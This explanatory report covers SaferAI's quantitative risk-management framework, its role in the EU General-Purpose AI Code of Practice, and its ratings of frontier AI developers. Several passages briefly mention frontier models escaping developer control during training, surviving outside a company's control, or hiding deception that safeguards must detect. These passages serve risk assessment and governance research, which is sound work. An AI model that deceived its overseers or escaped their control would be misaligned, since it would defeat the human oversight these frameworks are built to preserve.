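# SaferAI's risk-management proposals and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

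## SaferAI and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on managing risks from artificial intelligence. It argues that companies building the most capable AI models should manage risk as aviation, nuclear power and finance do, by deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable, estimating the risk an activity poses, and stopping the activity if the estimate exceeds the limit. In 2024 and 2025 SaferAI took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

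General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different kinds of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. SaferAI's proposals relate to the last of these.

### The organisation

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, which runs training courses in responsible AI, and his profile on the OECD's AI policy site lists him as a SaferAI board member. Adam Gleave gave SaferAI about a quarter of his budget on Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, and described its staff there. According to Gleave, the head of research, Malcolm Murray, had been a managing vice-president at the advisory firm Gartner and had more than ten years' experience of risk management. The head of standards, James Gealy, had been an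 engineer in aviation, and the head of policy, Chloe Touzet, had spent five years at the OECD. Gleave also noted that many of the team were junior and that its experienced members had mostly worked in neighbouring fields, which is perhaps to be expected of an organisation that wants to use methods from those fields.

SaferAI researches how to model and measure AI risk. It also rates AI companies on how well they manage risk, and Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported the first ratings for TIME in October 2024. Its staff help write technical standards, and its recruitment page mentions both JTC 21, the European committee writing the technical specifications for the AI Act, and a G7 task force at the OECD. SaferAI also advises governments and companies. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave shortly after the Code came out,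 said that SaferAI had co-written the risk framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

SaferAI gets its money from grantmakers, private donors and contracts. The public record is partial, since SaferAI told Manifund that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, lists grants from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, of $95,000 in its 2024 round and $200,000 plus a further $111,000 in its 2025 round. Governments also pay SaferAI. A British contract notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), records £63,542.92 for a review of the risk assessment methods of the UK's AI institute. The ministry awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons no one else could do the work.

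In February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that the AI Office had chosen a group of organisations, including SaferAI, for a three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SaferAI builds the risk models and briefs the AI Office on new developments. The contract came more than six months after the Code, so it cannot have shaped SaferAI's position during the drafting. But SaferAI now works for the body that supervises companies under the Code, which is relevant when weighing its comments on how the Code is working.

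### What the AI Act asks of providers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its two layers of rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 covers every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give firms that build on its model the information they need.

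Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, lists four:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
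- to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model falls into this group once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, but a company can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* judged that the threshold covered every frontier model of the time.

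Article 55 is short and depends largely on terms like "adequate" and "state of the art". It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but doesn't specify how to estimate that risk, how much is acceptable, or who inside the company should decide. Article 56 fills the gap by having the AI Office arrange for codes of practice. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, a code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and its measures for systemic risks should be proportionate and "take into consideration their severity and probability". Some of the vocabulary of risk management was therefore in the law before drafting of the Code began, and a clause in the Code about the probability of harm may simply carry out Article 56.

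The same article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. Even providers that disliked parts of the Code therefore had some reason to want it to succeed.

### What a provider gains by signing

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs gets a way of demonstrating compliance with the Act that the Commission has said it will accept. Under Article 55(2), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" for this purpose until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a European technical standard that the Commission has formally requested. Only harmonised standards can give a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities start from the assumption that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. Commentators sometimes apply the term to the Code, which is legally incorrect.

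In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Washington think tank CSIS expected the Code to have "similar effects" to a presumption of conformity, while acknowledging that the law reserves that term for standards. CSIS based this on a power in Article 56 that let the Commission approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the Union. The amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed that power when it replaced the paragraph. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

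The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

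The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. The Code's exact wording matters because the AI Office, whose enforcement powers began in August 2026, will hold most of the leading developers to it.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened a public consultation and a call for participants on 30 July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the online opening plenary, and three rounds of drafting followed.

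| Date | Step | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Consultation opens | Closed 18 September 2024; 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | Until 28 November 2024; 354 survey responses |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | Until 15 January 2025; 336 survey responses |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Until 30 March 2025 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | |

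The counts of submissions come from the European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text appeared ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The AI Office published no other drafts in the four months between the third draft and the final text, so changes made in that period are the hardest to trace to their source.

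Participants worked in four groups. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, group 2 with identifying and assessing systemic risk, group 3 with technical measures for reducing it, and group 4 with how companies govern risk internally. The Safety and Security chapter came from the work of groups 2, 3 and 4.

Chairs and vice-chairs, not the participants, wrote the text. The AI Office selected them for expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on internal governance, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. These three and six vice-chairs drafted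 the Safety and Security chapter. No one from SaferAI was among them, so it could influence the chapter only by persuading the drafters.

Like other participants, it had two regular ways of doing so: speaking at the working group meetings that followed each draft and commenting in writing. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), respondents chose a level of agreement with each measure and could then answer open questions and attach documents. Each organisation could submit one form. The format suits participants with precise amendments to propose, but it leaves chairs with several hundred forms to digest in a few weeks.

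In every round, the chairs and vice-chairs also met providers in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls providers the Code's "main addressees". Article 56 similarly lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, academics and other experts "may support the process".

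SaferAI had campaigned for civil society to have a substantial role in the drafting, which was not guaranteed. On its recruitment page, SaferAI says it built a coalition for an open drafting process and held a workshop in Brussels for more than 50 people, together with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. The process was open, but it is hard to tell from this account how much the coalition contributed to that.

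### The question of credit

Careful reading can show which of SaferAI's proposals are in the final text of the Code, but it is harder to establish whether SaferAI put them there, and its own descriptions do not settle the matter. *Research Scientist*, a SaferAI job advert, calls the organisation "a primary contributor" to EU standards and to the Code, without naming a clause. In his 2025 talk, Campos was more modest, saying that SaferAI's risk management framework "has now been largely improved upon by the Code of Practice". His remark implies that the two are similar, but not necessarily that the Code was derived from the framework.

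The same idea could have reached the chairs in many other ways. The third draft lists its influences as the literature on AI governance, international approaches, industry best practice, and the expertise of providers and working group members. Several companies had already published frontier safety frameworks, which set out their own policies on severe risks. Other participants may also have asked for the same thing as SaferAI in the same survey.

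The date a measure first appeared gives some evidence of whether SaferAI influenced it. If the measure was already in the November 2024 draft, comments on that draft cannot have produced it, though a submission to the September consultation might have. The case for influence is stronger if the measure first appeared in the second or third draft, after SaferAI had asked for it in writing. It is stronger still if the wording is unusual and a chair or another participant remembers where it came from.

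Whether a proposal is in the Code is a separate question, with three possible verdicts. A proposal is *taken up* if the final Safety and Security chapter contains it in substance, even in different words. It is *weakened* if the chapter contains a softer form of it, such as one option among several or a duty with a wide exception. For example, if a participant had asked that companies review their risk management framework every six months, the verdict would be "weakened", because the Code requires a review at least once a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A proposal is *left out* if the final chapter has nothing that serves the same purpose, even if an earlier draft contained the proposal and the chairs later removed it, although such a removal is often the best available evidence of what people were arguing about.

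## SaferAI's method papers: risk management from other industries applied to AI

SaferAI's method grew out of criticism of Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs), the earliest frontier safety frameworks. A developer with an RSP names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises to strengthen its protections, or pause, if a model has them. Siméon Campos posted an essay against RSPs in October 2023, when Anthropic had just published the first one and ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, was promoting the idea to other companies.

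Campos had spent about ten months on AI standards committees and a few months studying the safety rules of dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. He compared RSPs with ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. His main complaint was that RSPs limited what a model could do without saying how much risk of harm was acceptable. Anthropic's policy, for example, called a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, "unlikely" to be able to survive outside the company's control. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, a huge difference when the outcome is a catastrophe. One danger sign ARC Evals had suggested was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a bioweapon as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked why the threshold was most people, and whether it would be acceptable if the model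 could do this for a tenth of them. A company can't answer that without saying what probability of an attack it is willing to accept.

Campos also objected that RSPs did not include a systematic search for risks, so a company could overlook one, as engineers at Chernobyl had done. ARC Evals' version let a developer exceed its own limits if it feared that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. He called this the "white knight clause" and argued that any company could invoke it, because none sees itself as reckless.

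Campos instead proposed the sequence that most hazardous industries follow. A company first decides what probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then lists the risks, estimates each one, reduces those that exceed the limit, keeps monitoring, and reports the results to the people exposed. He also wanted an independent panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists to test whether Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were good enough. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that a particular state steals an ASL-3 model, then the chance that someone uses the stolen copy to build a bioweapon. Campos had already asked some forecasters and researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers of up to 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence, but he wanted companies to estimate this kind of figure properly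 and publish it.

Supporters of RSPs accepted part of this. One commenter under the essay agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient and said the real disagreement was whether adopting them now would make stronger regulation easier or harder to get later. Supporters expected regulation to become easier, because a published policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise, shows lawmakers what companies can already do, and gets people used to the idea that a developer may have to stop. They thought the likely alternative to RSPs was less action, not the full risk management that Campos wanted. Campos feared that lawmakers would mistake a weak policy for a strong one, and that dangerous models would arrive before anyone corrected the mistake.

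As the supporters had argued, company policies did give regulators something to build on, since the chairs of the Code listed industry best practice among their influences. Campos himself, when he and his colleagues wrote their own framework, kept the central feature of an RSP, a threshold that triggers a duty.

### When the framework appeared

The framework dates from 2024 or 2025, depending on the version. SaferAI wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post online by 18 October 2024, that it had "recently published" a risk management framework. Some version must have existed by 2 October, when Chow reported SaferAI's first ratings of AI companies, because SaferAI had adapted the ratings from it. The 2024 version had three parts, which covered identifying risks, setting a tolerance and analysing risks against it, and mitigating risks. It did not cover companies' internal governance,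 which SaferAI said it would add later.

The full paper, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 10 February 2025), added governance as a fourth part. It also introduced the terms "key risk indicator" and "key control indicator" for what the 2024 post had called capability thresholds and mitigation objectives.

SaferAI's ideas on risk tolerance, risk modelling and paired thresholds were public about a month before the first draft of the Code, so the chairs could have read them. The governance part of the framework became public only between the second and third drafts, so the published paper can't be the source of any governance measure in the first two.

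### Identifying risks

Campos and colleagues' framework begins with risks that other researchers have already described. A developer should take these from published catalogues, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model and the developer writes down its reasons. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, writing in AI Frontiers in July 2025, noted that Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation and that Meta's omitted loss of control. Under the framework, each company would have had to justify its omission in writing.

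The framework relies on open-ended red teaming to find risks that nobody has thought of and that catalogues therefore miss. Testers in ordinary red teaming attack a model to see whether it will do particular harmful things, but in open-ended red teaming they look for anything that might change how dangerous the model is. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. A model that learned nothing about pathogens in training could still help with a biological weapon if a user gave it the right documents. A developer whose risk model covered only knowledge from training would have to revise that risk model.

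Red teaming is one of the few parts of the framework that comes from AI companies, and Campos and colleagues call OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model a good foundation. But they want more independence, so they ask developers to include outside testers as well as staff, give them enough time and access to the model, and promise not to suppress what they find.

The next step, risk modelling, comes from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in these industries use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a pump failing, and branches forward through what could happen next. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For an AI model, a scenario might start with a criminal group using the model to find a software flaw. The group then writes malware, gets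 into a company's network and causes damage. If analysts can estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, they can multiply these chances to get the probability of the whole chain.

Researchers outside SaferAI were also applying risk management from other industries to AI by the time the chairs were finishing the Code. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted techniques from nuclear power and aerospace.

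### From a risk tolerance to thresholds

The second part of the framework, risk analysis and evaluation, starts with the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time, such as expected deaths or economic damage per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a description of a scenario with a limit on its probability. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

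A tolerance alone is of little use to an engineer deciding whether today's model needs better safeguards, because nobody can measure the yearly risk directly. The framework therefore translates the tolerance into measurable indicators. A key risk indicator (KRI) shows how much risk the model poses, such as its score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator (KCI) shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attempts to get round it that fail. Banks routinely use such indicators to track fraud, system failures and other operational risks.

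Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold, which the developer must reach if a model reaches the KRI threshold. The risk model determines how strict the KCI threshold must be to keep the risk within the tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. If the developer can't reach the required KCI threshold, it must pause development until it can.

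Campos, who posts on the forum LessWrong as simeon c, has complained that AI safety researchers use "risk thresholds" for both the tolerance and the indicator. A test score can measure the indicator, but no test can set the tolerance, which is a preference about how much risk to accept. A company that treats the two as one can hide an unreasonable choice behind a technical-looking number.

Campos and colleagues suggest connecting test scores with real harm through a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. The experts might identify which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then make up the test. With most AI benchmarks, researchers instead collect hard problems first and only later ask what a high score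 means for safety.

The paper gives a fictional example of a finished pair. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model against theft at level 3 of a security scale published by RAND, an American research institute. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. In a footnote, Campos and colleagues say that establishing such a link with current methods "remains challenging".

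The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler case. The numbers here are invented, and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that criminals make 20 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack with a model's help, and that each attempt would have a 2% chance of success if nothing stopped them from using the model. Suppose also that the developer's safeguards stop 95% of attempts, so that 5% get through. The expected number of successful attacks is then

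20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years on average. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, this is twice too high. Without safeguards the expected number would be 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so the developer may let through at most 0.01 / 0.4 = 2.5% of attempts. Its safeguards must stop 97.5%.

In this example the KRI is the test score that experts associate with a 2% chance of success, and the KCI is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. A more capable model, or a larger number of attackers, raises the KCI threshold even though the tolerance stays the same:

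| Attempts a year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes without safeguards | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 97.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 98.75% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 99.5% |

The tolerance accounts for severity when it is defined as the number of attacks expected each year multiplied by the damage from each. If each attack did $500 million of damage, 0.02 attacks a year would mean an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year would correspond to $5 million. But this product treats five $1 million attacks a year as equal to a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million attack. Society may well mind the rare large loss more, which is a reason to set separate limits for different levels of severity.

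Campos and colleagues also describe risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants to focus on coding could allot more of its total risk to cyberattacks and less to other dangers, with experts advising on the expected benefits.

### The aviation standard

The best-known tolerance of this kind comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that "failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing" occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

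These numbers are not directly comparable with the examples for AI, though they look far stricter, because the aviation limit applies to each hour of flight. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year at exactly that rate would expect 0.1 catastrophic failures a year, which is ten times the tolerance in the illustration above. A fair comparison would also have to account for severity, since an airliner carries a few hundred people and some of the AI scenarios involve millions of deaths. The aviation standard is more useful to SaferAI as proof that a regulator can set a numerical limit in advance and make manufacturers design to it.

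Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set risk tolerances through a democratic process, because the public bears the risk. No regulator had set one for AI, so they asked developers to choose and publish their own in the meantime, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. In AI Frontiers, Papadatos again argued that regulators should set the limits, but conceded that limits were still hard to define for all AI risks.

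### Reducing risk, and starting before training

Risk treatment, the third part of the framework, means putting in place safeguards that meet the KCI thresholds. Campos and colleagues divide these safeguards into three types. Containment measures, which come mostly from information security, control who can access the model, for example by isolating the computers that store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model once it is available, and include filters on questions and answers and customer identity checks like those used in banking.

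The third type, assurance processes, has no real counterpart in other industries. Capability tests can show that a model is safe only while it is too weak to do serious harm. Once it could do such harm, the developer needs positive evidence that it won't, perhaps from looking inside the model for signs of deception. Campos and colleagues wrote that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for language models, so they asked developers for a credible plan to develop one. This requirement is weaker than their general rule that a developer must stop development when it can't reach a KCI threshold, and they don't say when a plan would no longer be enough.

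The framework then calls for the developer to test the model repeatedly, both during training and after release. An aircraft becomes dangerous when it takes off, but an AI model might cause harm while still in training, for instance if it escaped its developer's control. Its capabilities can also grow after training, when someone gives it new tools or finds a better way of prompting it. The framework also says that testers should try as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and that independent outsiders should check their methods.

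Most of the risk-management work comes before the final training run begins. A developer can model the known risks, set its risk tolerance and choose its thresholds by then. It can also use scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve with more computing power, to predict which key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds the new model will cross. That leaves open-ended red teaming and measuring the KRIs for later.

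Campos and colleagues give two main reasons for this order. Some safeguards, especially strong security, take a long time to build, and a company with a finished model and a release date is under commercial pressure to accept weaker ones. Early preparation also answers the complaint that risk management slows companies down, because safety staff can work in parallel with the people building the model. The plan depends on the forecasts being roughly right. If a model turns out much more capable than its developer predicted, the developer will have a finished product without adequate safeguards.

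The framework uses a risk register, an ordinary tool of corporate risk management, to keep track of all this. The register lists every risk with the person responsible, the level of risk before and after safeguards, its KRIs and KCIs and how they are paired, and a plan of action. In its summary of the paper, SaferAI distinguished the register, which staff update all the time, from the company's risk management policy, which should rarely change.

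### Who decides and who checks

The fourth part, risk governance, draws mainly on finance and on the rules for publicly listed companies. Each risk has a risk owner, a senior manager personally responsible for managing it. SaferAI called naming a risk owner a "simple yet undiscussed practice" in AI. A committee of senior managers makes the main decisions, following rules agreed beforehand on when to go ahead and when to stop.

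A separate executive, often called the chief risk officer, oversees the risk management process and challenges managers' decisions. This person must not own any of the risks, because someone who has to meet a release date is badly placed to judge whether the release is safe. A central risk function supports the chief risk officer by tracking risks across the company and preparing information for the board.

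Internal auditors then check whether the whole system works. They are employees, but they report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers whose work they examine. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Campos and colleagues add external auditors for technical matters that a company's own auditors may not understand.

This division between managers responsible for a risk, specialists who oversee them and auditors who check both is the "three lines of defence" model. Before SaferAI recommended the model for AI, Schuett had suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) how AI companies could apply it, and had described it as best practice in many industries.

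In the framework, the board of directors sits above the three lines and oversees senior management, usually through a risk or audit committee, looking beyond the next release. Campos and colleagues accept that a separate body can do the same work, and mention Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example.

Formal structures fail if bad news doesn't reach top executives. Managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good results and leave out problems, so executives may hear only a fraction of what their staff know. The framework therefore includes a "just culture", an idea from aviation in which people can report mistakes without fear of punishment, and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. Companies would also tell the public about the risks they create and how they govern them. Listed companies in the United States already report the risks to their own business every year, and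 Campos and colleagues would extend this to risks to society.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Governance is the easiest part of the framework to move from one industry to another, because a company can appoint a risk owner and an internal auditor without estimating any probabilities. Thresholds are harder to move, since they depend on probability estimates that AI companies mostly can't make, although aviation companies can.

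Aircraft engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail, and the designs they certify stay largely the same for years. AI developers replace their models every few months, often with models that have new capabilities. The aviation standard also covers failures of the aircraft, such as worn parts, whereas AI safeguards face attackers who look for ways around them. In the illustration, safeguards stopped 95% of attempts, but that figure could fall sharply within a day if one criminal found a reliable way past them and shared it.

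Evidence on AI safeguards and accidents is also limited. Ziosi and colleagues, who include Papadatos and James Gealy of SaferAI, point out that many safeguards are too new to have a long record of use in real conditions. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attracted public attention over those that were most frequent or severe. There may be no data on the rarest and worst outcomes.

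Errors in the inputs carry over to the result. Suppose the developer in the illustration improves its safeguards to 97.5% and believes it has met its tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year. If the true chance of success per attempt is 10%, not 2%, the expected number of attacks is 20 × 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.05 a year, five times the limit. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake, and at that rate many years could pass without an attack to expose it.

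The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, made a moderate form of this objection in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It wrote that conventional approaches to risk management "may not be adequate" for some severe risks, because developers must prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged. It presented companies' frontier safety frameworks as an additional layer for such cases.

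The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of AI systems more capable than humans, goes much further. According to MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, even the smartest people could not list every way frontier AI might go wrong, and the omissions could be fatal. MIRI calls some outcomes "unexpectable" because they would come from a system unlike anything humans have dealt with. If this is right, a developer could estimate every risk in its register correctly and still have no idea of the total risk.

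MIRI and Campos agree on more than this suggests. In his 2023 essay, Campos wrote that the less people understand a system, the harder it is to show that it is safe. He thought a company that can't show its risk is below the limit has failed, whatever the reason for its ignorance. On that view, uncertainty is a reason not to go ahead, and a developer with no credible estimate should stop. But a company required to produce a number may well produce a reassuring one. The framework uses outside testers and auditors to guard against this, but they would have the same poor evidence.

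SaferAI's main reply, in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, is that companies already make these judgements without writing them down. In the post's hypothetical example, two people argue over whether Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are sufficient. One describes a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of it at about 5% and, when pressed, says that this is acceptable. Their seemingly technical dispute about safeguards involves two separate questions, how likely the harm is and how much of it to accept. A company that publishes only a capability threshold has answered both in private, so outsiders have no stated answers to dispute.

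This is a good argument for stating the tolerance openly, but a weaker one for trusting the risk estimate that the tolerance is compared with. To defend the estimate, SaferAI relies on the history of nuclear power. Papadatos has likened current AI risk management, with its qualitative judgements, to nuclear safety before 1975, the year of the first full probabilistic study of American reactors. SaferAI concedes that the early nuclear estimates were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism. Engineers and regulators improved the methods over time and learned a great deal about how reactors could fail.

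The comparison with nuclear power holds only in part. Nuclear engineers in 1975 also had to estimate the probability of events that had hardly ever happened, but they could build those estimates from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and the physics of a reactor did not change from year to year. AI developers have few components with known failure rates. The exercise of estimating risk is probably still useful to them. To estimate the risk of a cyberattack, analysts have to spell out who would attack, by what steps and where a model would help, and that can show which capabilities to test for even if the final number is wrong by a factor of ten.

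Campos and colleagues write in their conclusion that current quantitative methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance, though the whole system of thresholds depends on this step. SaferAI also acknowledged that thresholds should account for how a developer deploys a model and how many copies run at once, but said it left this out to keep the framework close to what companies already did. It has since tried to supply some of the missing risk estimates with probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

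Ziosi and colleagues list many problems that remain unsolved in 2026. Most companies still use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk, a practice Campos criticized in 2023. These thresholds miss harms that capability tests don't detect, including harms to fundamental rights. There is also no agreed way to combine test results, incident reports and data on how people use a model into one estimate. Numerical estimates can give a "false sense of precision", especially when used to compare very different dangers.

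Another problem is the choice of baseline. Many developers now assess marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds compared with a baseline such as the internet without AI, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each company compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. A fixed risk tolerance like the one SaferAI wants would prevent this, but only if companies could measure the total. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) to discuss common risk tiers also started from the premise that, without more standardisation, it was hard to see the overall risk or compare developers.

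To apply SaferAI's idea of a risk budget across several dangers, a company must also be able to add them up. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether other industries' methods of adding up risks work for frontier AI. Economic losses from cyberattacks, deaths from a biological weapon and the erosion of public trust have no obvious common unit. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

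## SaferAI's ratings of AI developers

SaferAI turned its framework into a scoring system to compare what AI companies promise with what it thinks they should promise. It published its first set of ratings about six weeks before the first draft of the Code, and its second a week after the final text.

### October 2024: six companies, graded out of five

In the first round, on 2 October 2024, SaferAI graded each company from 0, for no risk management, to 5. Only a grade above 4 counted as "strong". The grade covered the three parts of SaferAI's 2024 framework: identifying, analysing and reducing risks. The raters drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards (reports released with new models). They assessed the companies' own red teaming but did not test any models themselves. TIME had to correct its article on this point.

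Chow reported that SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score, 2.2 out of 5, which it labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI 0. Campos said xAI had published almost nothing about risk management and hoped it would publish more within six months.

Companies fell furthest short on risk tolerance, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI left internal governance out of its ratings to avoid counting the same thing twice. A company with a capable risk officer, for example, should be better at finding and reducing risks, for which it would already get credit.

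### July 2025: 65 criteria

For the second round, published on 17 July 2025, SaferAI replaced the grades with percentages and scored companies on 65 criteria. It added governance as a fourth dimension. It also stopped counting research papers and system cards, and scored only frontier safety frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave three reasons for the narrower scope. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a system card may describe something a company did once. Large companies publish more than small ones, which could tilt the scores in their favour. System cards also vary too much in detail, even within one company, for a fair comparison.

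No company was rated better than "weak". TIME reported scores of 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Campos said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. He called its release of the Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure".

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the ratings did not "take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that the company's approach to safety went well beyond what the ratings covered. SaferAI had indeed deliberately excluded everything outside the framework. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

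### The December 2025 paper: twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues, all from SaferAI, described the full method in a December 2025 paper and used it to score twelve companies on 65 criteria each, for a total of 780 scores. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
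| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
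| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows what Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling. They took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the usual weights. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

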